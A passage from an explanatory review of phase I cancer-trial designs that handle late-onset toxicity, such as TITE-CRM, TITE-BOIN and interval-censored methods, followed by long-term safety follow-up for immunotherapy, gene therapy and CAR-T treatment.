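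Published reports rarely give enough detail to check whether the weights suited the drug. The review that reconstructed the cisplatin trial examined 61 trials that used the TITE-CRM, with windows from 3 to 104 weeks and a median of 12. Linear weights were used in 33 trials and other weights in nine. But 35 trials did not report when DLTs occurred, and only five gave enough detail to repeat the final analysis. So after more than 20 years of use, there is little evidence from real trials about how often DLTs occur evenly through the window.

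### What the convergence proof assumes

Cheung and Chappell proved that, "under certain conditions", the recommended dose converges to the correct one, meaning that if the trial kept enrolling patients indefinitely, it would eventually settle on that dose.

One condition is that pending patients become a negligible share of the total. Zhou and Ji explain that this happens if the window and the recruitment rate are both finite. With a 15-week window and one patient a week, about 15 patients are pending at any time, which is half of a 30-patient trial but 0.5 percent of a 3,000-patient one. The proof does not require DLTs to occur evenly over the window, because everyone who finishes it has a weight of 1, and in a large enough trial these patients determine the result even if the linear weights are wrong for pending patients.

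The curve also has to be close enough to the truth. It has only one adjustable number, so it usually cannot match the true DLT probability at every dose. A standard condition is that fitting the curve to the true probability at any single dose would identify the true MTD. Suppose the ordinary CRM's power curve has prior guesses of 5, 12, 25, 40 and 55 percent and a target of 25 percent, and the true probabilities are 10, 15, 25, 35 and 45 percent, so dose 3 is the MTD. A curve fitted to the 10 percent at dose 1 would predict 20 percent at dose 2 and 34 percent at dose 3, and would wrongly identify dose 2 as the MTD.

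This example does not meet the condition, but a long trial could still find the right dose. Results at dose 2 would predict 29 percent at dose 3, which is closer to the target than the 15 percent at dose 2, so the trial would move up. The condition is enough to guarantee convergence but not always necessary.

Convergence offers limited reassurance for a trial of 10 to 50 patients, and it does not cap the number who receive a toxic dose. Because the MTD depends on the window, a trial with a six-month window could also converge to a dose that causes severe harm in month 9.

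### Patients who leave early

The argument that pending patients become negligible holds only if they eventually complete follow-up. In cancer trials, many leave before then. Their follow-up stays incomplete however long the trial continues, so the investigators have to decide how to count it.

Suppose a dose has a true DLT probability of 25 percent, and 60 percent of patients would leave during the window if they did not have a DLT first. Departures are spread evenly over the window and are unrelated to toxicity. The table shows the DLT probability that a very large trial at this dose would estimate.

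| How patients who leave without a DLT count | DLTs spread evenly | All DLTs in the last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded | 37% | 28% |
| As if they had finished safely | 18% | 12% |
| Linear weight for the time completed | 25% | 17% |

Discarding these patients makes the dose look too toxic, as it does in the rolling six design, while counting them as finished makes it look too safe, because some would have had a DLT if they had stayed. Linear weights estimate the risk correctly if DLTs occur evenly over the observation window. If DLTs come late, linear weights underestimate the risk, and enrolling more patients would not correct the error, because each new group would include the same share of incomplete records.

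A real trial is much smaller, and including very short records can cause problems even when the weights are correct. Biard, Cheng and colleagues, in *A simulation study of approaches for handling disease progression*, studied this for a trial in advanced sarcoma, a cancer of the soft tissues. The trial had five doses, an eight-week window and a target of 25 percent. Patients' disease typically progressed after about six weeks, so around 60 percent would leave before the end of the window. The researchers compared three approaches:

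- Strategy A counts everyone who leaves as one of the planned 24 patients and keeps their partial weight.
- Strategy B replaces patients who leave in the first half of the window but keeps their partial weight in the model.
- Strategy C also replaces them, and keeps only the follow-up that the model had already used to choose someone else's dose.

The next table gives results for a scenario in which dose 2 was the MTD and progression was equally common at every dose.

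| Approach | Chose the MTD | Chose a dose that was too high | Extra patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 62.7% | 25.0% | 0 |
| Strategy A | 53.4% | 33.9% | 0 |
| Strategy B | 57.3% | 31.6% | 6.5 |
| Strategy C | 58.8% | 26.6% | 6.5 |

Under strategy A, the trial chose the correct dose less often, and nearly all of the additional errors were doses that were too high. Replacing the patients who left early helped, but removing their short records improved safety more. When the MTD was one of the higher doses, strategy B chose it slightly more often than strategy C did, but it also chose doses that were too high more often.

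Strategy C cannot discard the records of all patients who leave early, because the model may have used some of those records before the patients left. Biard and colleagues consider it unethical to remove information that has already influenced another patient's dose. If recruitment is so slow that each patient finishes or leaves before the next arrives, this problem does not arise, and investigators can replace everyone who leaves and use the ordinary CRM.

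All of these results assume that patients leave for reasons unrelated to toxicity. If some leave because the drug makes them feel ill, they may be the patients most likely to have had a DLT later. Counting their follow-up as ordinary evidence of safety would then make the dose look safer than it is, and none of the three strategies corrects for this.

A similar problem arises when patients remain in the trial but stop taking the full dose. In the olaparib trial, if a patient had no DLT but received less than 80 percent of the planned olaparib, follow-up counted only up to the last day of full treatment. Someone who stopped after six weeks and remained well for the year would have a weight of 0.25 instead of 1. This rule avoided treating a year on little or no drug as evidence that patients could tolerate a year of full treatment. A DLT still counted in full, whenever it occurred.

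Biard and colleagues recommend strategy A if no more than 20 percent of patients are likely to leave during the window, and strategy C if 20 to 60 percent are. Above 60 percent, they advise changing the window, the eligibility criteria or the design.

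## Other designs that use unfinished follow-up, and how they compare

The TITE-CRM gives each pending patient a partial weight and fits one curve to the results from all doses. Later designs use the same unfinished follow-up in other ways. Some fill in the missing outcomes, some replace the curve with a printed table, and others estimate the risk in each treatment cycle separately. No design has performed best in every simulation. The ranking depends on which doses are toxic, when the toxicities occur and what rules stop the trial.

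### Filling in the missing outcomes

The simplest approach is to leave patients out while their outcomes are pending, but this overstates toxicity because patients who have a DLT count immediately, while those who don't count only at the end of the window.

Suppose a trial with a 12-week window enrols one patient a week at a dose with a 30 percent DLT probability, and DLTs occur evenly over the window. After 24 weeks, 12 patients have had time to finish, and on average 3.6 of them have had a DLT. The other 12 are on average about halfway through. About 1.8 of them have had a DLT and 10.2 are pending. If the investigators left out the pending patients, they would count 5.4 DLTs in 13.8 patients, or 39 percent.

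Pending patients have a lower remaining risk than new ones because they have already come through part of the window. In this example, about 18 percent of them will have a DLT later. For a patient with weight w at a dose with DLT probability p, the formula is:

chance of a later DLT = (1 − w)p / [(1 − w)p + (1 − p)]

The investigators do not know p, which is what they are trying to estimate. The EM-CRM, which Yuan and Yin proposed in 2011, gets round this by repeating two steps. It uses a provisional value of p to calculate how many DLTs to expect among the pending patients, then re-estimates p as if those DLTs had happened. (EM stands for expectation-maximisation, the general name for this procedure.)

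In a simplified example, six patients have received the same dose. One has had a DLT, two have finished the observation window without one, and three are halfway through it. The provisional value is 30 percent.

| Round | DLT probability used | DLTs expected among the three pending patients | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 0.53 | 1.53 / 6 = 25.5% |
| 2 | 25.5% | 0.44 | 1.44 / 6 = 24.0% |
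| 3 | 24.0% | 0.41 | 1.41 / 6 = 23.5% |
| Final | 23.2% | 0.39 | 1.39 / 6 = 23.2% |

Leaving out the pending patients would give a DLT rate of one in three, or 33 percent, while counting them as finished without a DLT would give one in six, or 17 percent.

Liu, Yin and Yuan developed a Bayesian version, the DA-CRM, in *Bayesian data augmentation dose finding with continual reassessment method and delayed toxicity* (2014). It draws a random outcome for each pending patient instead of using an average, then draws a plausible dose-toxicity curve given the records completed with those outcomes, and repeats both steps many times. The spread of the curves shows how uncertain the estimates are.

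Filling in outcomes adds no information about the drug. A pending patient will either have no DLT, with probability 1 − p, or have one later, with probability (1 − w)p. These probabilities add up to 1 − wp, which is what a pending patient contributes in the TITE-CRM. Zhou and Ji show that the TITE-CRM, EM-CRM and DA-CRM would give identical results if they used the same curve and timing model, and estimated timing and toxicity together.

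The TITE-CRM usually assumes that DLTs occur evenly across the window, while the other two methods estimate the timing from the trial's own results. Zhou and Ji tested the effect of this choice by putting several timing models into one design. In the trials below, 80 percent of DLTs came in the last quarter of the window.

| Timing model | Patients treated above the MTD | Patients treated at the MTD | Trials that chose the correct MTD |
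|---|---|---|---|
| DLTs spread evenly | 21.6% | 32.5% | 51.0% |
| Type used in the DA-CRM | 20.3% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Type used in the EM-CRM | 18.7% | 27.3% | 48.3% |

The EM-CRM's timing model protected some patients from excessive doses but also kept more patients below the MTD. The effect was almost the same when only half of the DLTs came in the second half of the window. Much of this effect therefore seems to come from a general tendency towards low doses, which investigators could also get by choosing a lower target.

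### Tables prepared in advance

All three methods require refitting a model for each dosing decision. Lin and Yuan say in *Time-to-Event Model-Assisted Designs to Accelerate Phase I Clinical Trials* that many clinicians find this opaque. They propose instead that statisticians work out the decisions before the trial and investigators look them up in a table.

Two complete-data designs already worked this way. The Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN) compares the DLT rate at the current dose with two thresholds. With a target of 30 percent and the usual settings, investigators raise the dose if the rate is 23.6 percent or less, lower it if the rate is 35.9 percent or more, and otherwise keep it. The keyboard design divides the possible DLT rates into intervals of equal width, such as 25 to 35 percent and 35 to 45 percent. It finds the interval most likely to contain the true rate and raises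 or lowers the dose accordingly.

Pending patients make such a table hard to print, because each could have completed any fraction of the window. Lin and Yuan replace 1 − wp with (1 − p)^w. For a patient halfway through the window at a dose with a 30 percent DLT probability, the exact value is 0.850 and the approximate one is 0.837. Only the sum of the weights then matters, so one patient at 30 percent of the window and another at 50 percent together count as 0.8 of a patient who has finished safely. In simulations, the approximation changed about 1.3 percent of dose assignments.

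Lin and Yuan call the result the TITE-keyboard design and illustrate it with invented results for a melanoma trial planned at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. The target DLT rate is 30 percent, and the observation window is three months. Two patients join each month, and they are treated in cohorts of three. By day 165, three patients have received dose 2. One has had a DLT, and the other two have completed a third and a sixth of the window, for a combined follow-up of 0.5 windows.

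When one of three patients has had a DLT and the other two are pending, investigators using the printed table keep the dose if the total follow-up without a DLT is above 1.88 and lower it otherwise. The total here is 0.5, so the next cohort receives dose 1. If the investigators had counted both pending patients as finished, they would have kept the dose.

| Day | Treated at dose 2 | DLTs | Pending | Total without a DLT, counting pending patients in part | Adjusted DLT rate | Next dose |
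|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 / 1.5 = 67% | Lower |
| 255 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 1 / 4 = 25% | Same |
| 300 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 5.5 | 1 / 6.5 = 15% | Higher |

The printed thresholds correspond to adjusted rates of roughly 25 and 35 percent, the edges of the target interval. On day 255 the trial came very close to a dose increase, which required a total of 3.07. The reduction on day 165 turned out to be unnecessary, since dose 2 became the MTD after three of the 12 patients eventually treated at it had a DLT. The trial took 14 months, compared with about 31.5 if each cohort had waited for complete results.

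TITE-BOIN, the time-to-event version of BOIN, replaces each pending outcome with its expected value and then applies the ordinary BOIN thresholds. Its decision table uses the pending patients' total follow-up, measured in observation windows. *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions* gives the entries for a target of 20 percent. Suppose nine patients have received a dose, two have had DLTs and two are pending. Two DLTs in nine is 22.2 percent, just below the 23.8 percent at which the dose must come down. The investigators may keep the dose only if the pending patients have completed a combined total of more than 1.59 windows. With a 28-day window, that is about 44.5 days out of a possible 56. If they have completed 24 and 18 days, the total is 42 and the next cohort receives a lower dose. Two days later, the total would be 46 and the dose would stay the same.

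The drawback of this simplicity is that the tables use results from the current dose only. Zhou and Ji give an example with a 20 percent target. The first patient has a DLT at dose 2, the second has none at dose 1, and the third finishes at dose 2 without a DLT. The fourth patient then receives the lower dose, even though the third did well, because one of the two patients at dose 2 has had a DLT. The TITE-CRM avoids this by combining the results from all doses.

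### Estimating the risk in each cycle

When treatment comes in cycles, investigators can estimate the risk in each one. Sinclair and Whitehead's interval-censored method does this for late toxicities, recording the cycle in which a DLT occurred but not the day. Each completed cycle counts as a full observation, so patients with unfinished follow-up need no weights.

Suppose three cohorts of three patients have received the same dose and have had time to complete three, two and one cycles respectively. One patient in the first cohort had a DLT in cycle 1. In the second cohort, one patient had a DLT in cycle 1 and another in cycle 2. The third cohort has had none.

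| Cycle | Patients observed | DLTs | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0% |

Multiplying the chances of getting through each cycle without a DLT gives a cumulative incidence of 1 − 0.78 × 0.75 × 1, or about 42 percent. Linear weights would give about 49 percent from the same records. Under linear weights, the third cohort counts as having passed only a third of its risk, even though two of the three DLTs so far came in the first cycle.

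Estimates from two or four patients are very unreliable, so the method also uses results from other doses. If π is the risk in cycle s for patients who have not yet had a DLT, the model is:

log(−log(1 − π)) = γₛ + θ × log(dose)

Each cycle has its own baseline γₛ, but all cycles share the slope θ. If θ is 1, doubling the dose squares the chance of getting through each cycle without toxicity. Risks of 30, 10 and 3.3 percent in successive cycles would become 51, 19 and 6.6 percent. Because the slope is shared, the more plentiful early results also inform the estimates for late cycles. Those estimates would be misleading if a higher dose made late toxicity much more common but barely affected early toxicity, as could happen with a drug that accumulates in an organ.

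### Calculating whether the decision would change

A doctor deciding whether to raise the dose may care less about the exact DLT probability than about whether the pending results could reverse the decision. *PoD-TPI* (Zhou, Guo and Ji, 2019) calculates the probability that each decision will be the one reached when everyone has finished the window. The decisions come from a complete-data design that normally gives the same answers as the keyboard design.

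Suppose the target DLT rate is 30 percent and three patients have received a dose. With complete results, investigators would raise the dose after no DLTs, keep it after one and lower it after two or three. One patient has finished the 28-day window without a DLT, and the other two have had none after 21 and 14 days. If the probability of a DLT is 25 percent and DLTs are equally likely at any time in the window, these two patients' chances of a later DLT are 7.7 and 14.3 percent.

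| Later DLTs | Probability | Decision with complete results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | Raise |
| 1 | 20% | Keep |
| 2 | 1% | Lower |

Zhou and colleagues recommend raising the dose only if the probability that this is the right decision is at least 80 percent. At 79 percent, the trial pauses. If both patients are still well the next day, the probability rises to 81 percent and the dose can go up. This example treats the DLT probability as known, while the full method averages over the uncertainty about it. The trial also pauses instead of keeping the current dose if the probability that the dose should come down exceeds 25 percent, or a stricter limit.

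They also require at least one patient at the current dose to have finished the window safely. Normolle and Lawrence described a similar minimum follow-up rule for the TITE-CRM in 2006.

Investigators who set the required probability at 100 percent will raise the dose only when no pending result could change the decision, as in the best-case and worst-case check. Zhou and Ji simulated this strict rule with a 28-day window. The simulated trials never gave a higher dose than complete results would have supported, and they lasted 541 days on average. Trials that waited for complete results averaged 594 days, and those using TITE-BOIN averaged 435. The strict rule therefore saved about a third as much time as TITE-BOIN.

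It did not reduce overdosing, since 21.1 percent of patients received a dose above the MTD in both designs. TITE-BOIN sometimes raised the dose too early, but it also sometimes held it back when complete results would have supported an increase. Even with complete results, a dose that is too high can appear safe, because three patients may all avoid a DLT by luck.

### Eight methods on the same simulated patients

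Statisticians usually test a new design in simulations they set up themselves, which tend to favor it. Barnett and colleagues instead compared eight existing methods, some of which they modified, on the same simulated patients. They used the trial described earlier, with six doses, up to 30 patients and a target of 39.1 percent over three six-week cycles. They ran 5,000 simulations of each method in each scenario and tuned every method's starting assumptions by the same procedure.

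The table describes the methods and gives their average results with a full set of stopping rules, across the four scenarios the paper discusses in detail.

| Method | Information used | Mean length | Mean number of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| TITE-CRM | Weighted follow-up, one-parameter curve | 45 weeks | 17 |
| Two-parameter TITE-CRM | Weighted follow-up, more flexible curve | 39 weeks | 14 |
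| Interval-censored | Risk of a DLT in each cycle | 46 weeks | 17 |
| Toxicity grades | Worst grade in each cycle | 41 weeks | 15 |
| Toxicity score | Types and grades combined | 29 weeks | 9 |
| TITE-BOIN | Table, total follow-up | 38 weeks | 18 |
| TITE-keyboard | Table, total follow-up | 57 weeks | 16 |
| Rolling keyboard | Table, best and worst cases | 63 weeks | 16 |

Barnett and colleagues ran every scenario under two sets of stopping rules. The smaller set stopped a trial once nine patients had received the recommended dose or 30 had enrolled. The full set also stopped it when the lowest dose looked unsafe, the highest looked very safe or the estimate of the MTD was precise enough. The percentages below are for correct decisions.

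| Scenario | Lighter rules | Full rules |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest dose is the MTD | Two-parameter TITE-CRM 87%, toxicity score 82%, TITE-CRM 80%, toxicity grades 41% | Toxicity score best, at 57% |
| Fourth dose is the MTD | Toxicity grades 62%, interval-censored 47%, all others below 30% | Toxicity grades and interval-censored best |
| Third dose is the MTD, with a sharp rise in risk above it | Table-based designs 83–93% | Interval-censored and table-based designs match the benchmark, toxicity score exceeds it |
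| Every dose is unsafe | No correct decision possible | Two-parameter TITE-CRM and toxicity score 72–73%, toxicity grades 50%, interval-censored 29% |

The benchmark is an imaginary trial that shows how every patient would react to every dose. When the MTD was the fourth dose, even the benchmark found it only about half the time because the third dose was nearly as toxic, so the low scores in that row partly reflect how hard it is to tell the two doses apart. The toxicity-grade method may have beaten the benchmark because the method's starting assumptions happened to match the true risks at the four lowest doses.

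In the third scenario, the first-cycle risk jumped from 5 percent at dose 3 to 80 percent at dose 4. A smooth curve cannot fit such a jump, which is not a problem for a table that treats each dose separately. Under the lighter rules, however, most methods found the right dose partly by giving the very dangerous fourth dose to about as many patients as received the third.

Across all 17 scenarios, Barnett and colleagues ranked the interval-censored method first and the two-parameter TITE-CRM second. The interval-censored method did worst when every dose was unsafe. It stopped for safety in 29 percent of trials and recommended the lowest dose in 50 percent, so it must have recommended a higher dose in the other 21 percent. It treated 14 patients on average, which Barnett and colleagues call unacceptable, while the two-parameter TITE-CRM treated eight.

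They blame the starting assumptions, which included five imaginary patients at the lowest dose. To illustrate roughly, suppose one of the five had a DLT. If two of the first three real patients then had DLTs, the combined rate would be three in eight, or 38 percent, instead of the 67 percent among the real patients alone. A team using this method should check how many real DLTs it takes to outweigh the imaginary patients.

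The two-parameter TITE-CRM made the opposite error, wrongly stopping half of the trials for safety when the lowest dose was the MTD, compared with 11 percent for the interval-censored method. It was therefore better at stopping unsafe trials partly because it stopped trials more often in general. The choice between the two depends on whether the team is more worried about treating patients at toxic doses or abandoning a usable drug.

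The stopping rules caused many of the errors. In the table-based designs, a trial had to stop if the first-cycle risk at the lowest dose was more than 80 percent likely to exceed 30 percent. Two DLTs among the first three patients are enough to trigger this rule. At a dose with a true risk of exactly 30 percent, that happens by chance in about 22 percent of trials. Barnett and colleagues suggest that conventional safety rules may be too strict for trials of late toxicity.

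They also acknowledge that their simulated data suited the interval-censored method better than the TITE-CRM. The risk of a DLT fell from cycle to cycle, which matched the interval-censored method's starting assumptions. Both versions of the TITE-CRM used linear weights, which gave a patient a weight of one-third after the first cycle and two-thirds after the second. At the target dose, 77 percent of DLTs occurred in the first cycle and 95 percent by the end of the second, so the correct weights were 0.77 and 0.95. Linear weights made doses look more toxic than they were, which may help explain why the TITE-CRM did well when the lowest dose was correct and badly when the fourth was. With weights matched to the timing of DLTs, the gap between the two methods might have been smaller.

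Barnett, Boix and colleagues (2022) later compared designs in *Dose Finding Studies for Therapies with Late-Onset Safety and Efficacy Outcomes*, using generated data that matched none of the designs' assumptions. A version of the TITE-CRM that tracks both toxicity and benefit did better than two alternatives, but they had proposed this version themselves, and they did not include the interval-censored method in the comparison.

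### The case for TITE-BOIN

Yuan, Lin and colleagues introduced TITE-BOIN in *Time-to-event Bayesian optimal interval design to accelerate phase I trials* (2018). They report that it finds the MTD about as accurately as the TITE-CRM, with "substantially better overdose control", and more accurately than the rolling six design. They concede that the TITE-CRM is less likely to give patients too little of the drug.

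Zhou and Ji's simulations largely support this. The table compares the TITE-CRM results given earlier with those for TITE-BOIN, in trials where half of the DLTs occur in the second half of the window. All results are averages over 18 scenarios.

| Result | TITE-CRM | TITE-BOIN |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct MTD | 55.4% | 54.1% |
| Chose a dose that was too high | 29.8% | 21.8% |
| Patients treated above the MTD | 27.0% | 21.1% |
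| Kept the dose when it should have come down, per 1,000 decisions | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| Raised the dose when it should have stayed the same, per 1,000 decisions | 7.9 | 18.4 |

TITE-CRM's main fault was staying too long at a toxic dose. TITE-BOIN raised the dose too soon more often, but overall its patients were less likely to receive an excessive dose.

Barnett and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. In their trials, TITE-BOIN needed more patients than most methods and gave many of them higher doses when every dose was unsafe. When the fourth dose was the MTD and the lighter rules applied, it chose that dose less than 30 percent of the time. The two comparisons used different windows, targets, starting assumptions and stopping rules, so neither refutes the other. The claim of better overdose control is plausible for ordinary trials but less so when even the lowest dose is too toxic.

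The evidence on speed also conflicts. Barnett and colleagues advise against the keyboard designs because trials using them took too long. With the fourth dose as the MTD and the lighter rules, the TITE-keyboard took 81 weeks on average, compared with 55 for the TITE-CRM. Lin and Yuan found almost no difference between the two designs. In one of their scenarios, with a three-month window, the two took 27.2 and 26.6 months, and the ordinary CRM took 49.8.

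A likely reason is that Lin and Yuan let neither design raise the dose until two patients at the current dose had finished the window. Barnett and colleagues let the TITE-CRM proceed after each cohort had completed a single cycle. They note that differences in the methods' rules affected trial length, so much of the apparent difference in speed may come from how long each trial required patients to wait.

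### What real trials use

Statisticians have produced far more designs than investigators have adopted. Riviere and colleagues reviewed 722 methodological papers published between January 1990 and September 2025, of which 491 proposed a new design or extended an old one. They identified 115 new designs that account for late-onset toxicity. Of these, 74 record only whether each patient has a DLT, and 22 model the time at which it occurs. They also counted 34 designs that model toxicity over several cycles. They chose not to rank the designs, on the grounds that the right choice depends on the trial.

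The review also collects surveys of actual trials. They cover different kinds of trial, so the percentages do not form a single trend.

| Trials surveyed | Designs used |
|---|---|
| 84 trials of targeted drugs, 2000–2010 | Rule-based 91%, model-based 8% |
| Trials of drug combinations, 2011–2013 | 3+3 or a modified version 88% |
| Phase I cancer trials, 2020–2022 | Rule-based 81.2%, model-based 6.4%, table-based designs such as BOIN 4.6% |
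| Protocols published 2017–2023 | Model-based and table-based together 19% |
| Industry protocols, 2021–2024 | 3+3 40%, BOIN 32% |

These figures combine time-to-event designs with ordinary ones. In the 2020–2022 survey, model-based and table-based designs together made up 11 percent of trials. Time-to-event versions of the CRM and BOIN can be only part of that, so probably fewer than one trial in ten used them.

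The growth of BOIN in industry protocols is harder to interpret. The FDA endorsed BOIN in 2021 as fit for the purpose of finding an MTD, and free software was also available, but Riviere and colleagues cannot separate the two effects. Investigators using ordinary BOIN still have to wait for complete results, so its spread does not show that more trials are using unfinished follow-up. It could make TITE-BOIN easier to adopt, since the two designs are identical when no patient's results are pending.

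An earlier review found 61 published trials that used TITE-CRM. A kidney cancer trial used TITE-BOIN, another time-to-event design, to choose the dose of sitravatinib, a targeted drug, given with two immunotherapies. *Sitravatinib in combination with nivolumab plus ipilimumab* reports a target toxicity rate of 30 percent, a nine-week window and a planned size of about 27 patients. With cohorts of three, waiting for each cohort's complete results would have taken nine successive windows, or at least 81 weeks.

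Riviere and colleagues suggest several reasons for the slow uptake. Many published designs come without usable software, although about half of recent papers provide code or offer it on request, up from roughly 30 percent in 2010. Clinicians and safety monitoring boards are often unfamiliar with the methods. Hospitals may also be unable to deliver checked data in time for each dose decision. Zhou and Ji add that drug companies and regulators worry about raising a dose on incomplete results and then seeing a DLT that would have prevented the increase.

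Teams also have little evidence from practice to weigh against these concerns. Riviere and colleagues note that researchers have tested many new designs mainly in simulations and have rarely shown that they outperform standard methods in real trials. Direct evidence would be hard to get, because a real trial never reveals the true DLT probability at each dose and investigators cannot rerun it with another design.

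## Follow-up after the dose has been chosen

Researchers choose the dose from the results of a few dozen people, however the trial's design accounts for pending patients. A trial that small will usually miss a rare harm, and it cannot count one that begins after the last patient finishes the observation window. Companies and regulators therefore keep collecting safety data after the dose is set, first in larger trials and then, if the drug reaches the market, from patients in ordinary care.

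### What zero events can rule out

Suppose none of the 30 patients in a trial has had liver failure. A trial of this size would see no cases about 4 percent of the time if the true risk were 10 percent (0.9 to the power of 30), and about 21 percent of the time if it were 5 percent. The result makes a risk above 10 percent unlikely but is quite compatible with 5 percent.

The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. If no event has occurred in n patients, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is about 3/n. It comes from finding the rate p at which a trial would see no events 5 percent of the time:

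(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule for groups of more than 30 to surgeons who reported operations without complications. In smaller groups the rule overstates the limit, but the exact limit is still high.

| Patients, none with the event | Rule of three | Exact limit |
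|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 63% |
| 6 | 50% | 39% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A trial of 30 patients may have treated only six at the recommended dose. If none of the six had a particular harm, the risk at that dose could still be as high as 39 percent.

The rule applies only to the period of observation. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a claim of zero events to ask how long the researchers followed patients, as well as how many they studied. Suppose 60 patients complete the first cycle of treatment, eight complete the sixth, and none has liver failure. The upper limit on the risk of liver failure is about 5 percent for the first cycle and 31 percent for the sixth. The data set no limit for the seventh cycle, and enrolling more patients would not provide one unless some of them completed that cycle.

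### Immunotherapy toxicities after treatment ends

Trials usually record serious side effects until a set time after the last dose. *Delayed immune-related events (DIRE) after discontinuation of immunotherapy* (Couey, Bell and colleagues, 2019) examined this period in 194 immunotherapy trials. Among the 127 trials that stated the period, the median was 90 days and the longest was 100. Some protocols excluded side effects that began more than 30 days after the last dose, or after the patient started another cancer treatment.

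The researchers then searched for immune-related illnesses first diagnosed at least 90 days after the last dose. They found 23 cases, including two at their own hospital. The median delay was six months and the longest was 28 months. These figures describe only late cases, because the search excluded earlier ones. More than half followed four doses or fewer, so a short course does not rule out a late reaction.

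One possible explanation is that these drugs keep acting after they have largely left the blood. Nivolumab attaches to a receptor that normally restrains T cells. Half of the drug leaves the blood in 12 to 20 days, but Couey and colleagues cite evidence that it occupies about 80 percent of the receptors for up to 90 days after a single dose, and 40 percent for more than eight months after three doses. A team that set the length of follow-up from blood levels alone would stop too soon.

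Only one of the 23 cases came from a published trial, an eye inflammation that began 157 days after treatment ended and that the researchers happened to notice in a table of DLTs. They found 16 more suspected cases, 14 of them from trials, but the reports gave too little detail to confirm them. Trial reports usually count onset from the first dose and omit when treatment stopped, so a toxicity in month 10 could have begun during treatment or long after it. The search also could not show how common late reactions are, because nobody knows how many treated patients the 23 cases came from. Kanjanapan's group, by contrast, found its late events among 352 enrolments.

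Durbin, Zubiri and colleagues (2025), in *Late-Onset Immune-Related Adverse Events After Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Therapy*, studied 795 patients admitted to Massachusetts General Hospital with immune-related side effects between 2011 and 2022. Half arrived within 2.7 months of starting treatment, but 86 patients (10.8 percent) arrived after more than a year. Late reactions were about as dangerous as early ones, with five of the 86 (5.8 percent) dying in hospital, the same proportion as among all 795.

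Many of these patients were still taking the drug, and 48 of the 86 had received a dose in the previous 60 days. Only five of the 795 patients arrived more than a year after their last dose. Much of the late toxicity therefore occurred during long treatment, and reactions that began long after treatment ended were less common.

The 10.8 percent is a share of hospital patients, not the risk for someone who takes the drug. Suppose a hospital admits 90 patients with early reactions and 10 with late ones, so 10 percent are late. If it then opens a clinic that treats half the early cases without admission, the late share rises to 18 percent, even though the risk of a late reaction has not changed. Massachusetts General did run urgent clinics that prevented many admissions.

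Dividing by everyone treated doesn't give the incidence either. The hospital gave these drugs to 5,236 patients during the study, of whom 86 is 1.6 percent. But some patients died within a year of starting treatment, and others started less than a year before the study ended, so neither group could have had a late admission. The count also leaves out people whom doctors treated without admitting them. The researchers knew when patients entered hospital but not when their symptoms began, so some of the late admissions may have been recurrences of earlier reactions. To estimate incidence, they would have needed the follow-up time of every treated patient.

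### Fifteen years of follow-up for gene therapies

Some gene therapies use a modified virus, called a vector, to insert a gene into the patient's DNA. If the vector lands near a gene that controls cell growth, it can switch that gene on and start a cancer. *Delivering genes with human immunodeficiency virus-derived vehicles* describes early treatment of an inherited immune deficiency, in which five of 20 patients developed leukaemia. In four of the five, the vector had activated the same gene, LMO2. With a quarter of patients affected, the trials were large enough to reveal the harm, but the cancers appeared years after treatment, far too late for any practical observation window.

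The FDA's *Long Term Follow-Up After Administration of Human Gene Therapy Products* (2020) recommends different periods for different products.

| Product | Recommended follow-up |
|---|---|
| Vectors that insert themselves into DNA | 15 years |
| Genome editing | Up to 15 years |
| Herpes virus vectors that can lie dormant | Up to 15 years |
| Microbes that can cause persistent infection | Up to 15 years |
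| Adeno-associated virus (AAV) vectors, which mostly stay outside the DNA | Up to 5 years |

These periods do not delay dose escalation. For the first five years, patients have at least one physical examination a year. After that, a yearly telephone call or questionnaire may be enough. A company can propose a shorter period if the vector disappears from the body, and it may not need long follow-up if the risk of delayed harm is low.

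For vectors that insert themselves into DNA, investigators can also look for an early warning of cancer. The FDA recommends testing suitable cells, often from blood, at least every six months for five years and then yearly, until the vector is undetectable. If at least 1 percent of the cells contain the vector, investigators map where it has inserted itself. Many insertion sites suggest that the sampled cells descend from many treated cells. If one site dominates, the descendants of a single cell may be taking over, so investigators repeat the test within three months. They monitor the patient closely if the pattern persists, the group of cells grows or the vector lies near a known cancer gene. Such a pattern raises the risk of cancer but does not always lead to it.

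Newer vectors are less likely to activate nearby genes, but they have not removed the risk. Eli-cel is a gene therapy for cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, an inherited brain disease that affects boys. *CRISPR-Cas editing technologies for viral-mediated gene therapies of human diseases*, a 2025 review, reports blood cancers in six of 67 treated patients, and *Gene therapy for the leukodystrophies* reports seven among more than 70 by spring 2024. Both figures are about one patient in ten. At that rate, a trial of 30 patients would have a 96 percent chance of at least one case if investigators followed everyone for long enough.

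### Second cancers after CAR-T cell therapy

In CAR-T cell therapy, doctors take T cells from a patient, add a gene that helps the cells recognise the cancer, and return them to the body. In November 2023 the FDA issued a statement about the risk of patients developing a new cancer of the T cells (Ghorashian, Sanderson and colleagues, 2025, *Position statement from the British Society of Blood and Marrow Transplantation*).

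Bassinet-Kiladjian, Grandvuillemin and colleagues (2026), in *Secondary cancer after CAR-T cell therapy*, searched the French database of suspected side effects and found 20 second cancers or related blood disorders in 19 patients, with a median delay of 9.5 months. Eleven cases affected the blood or immune system, including six acute myeloid leukaemias, and nine were solid tumours. Most patients already had risk factors for these diseases. The exception was a patient with a T-cell lymphoma of the skin, whose blood and skin both contained CAR-T cells. The database does not record everyone who received the treatment, so the risk cannot be calculated from these 20 cases, and recently treated patients had not had time to develop a slow-developing cancer.

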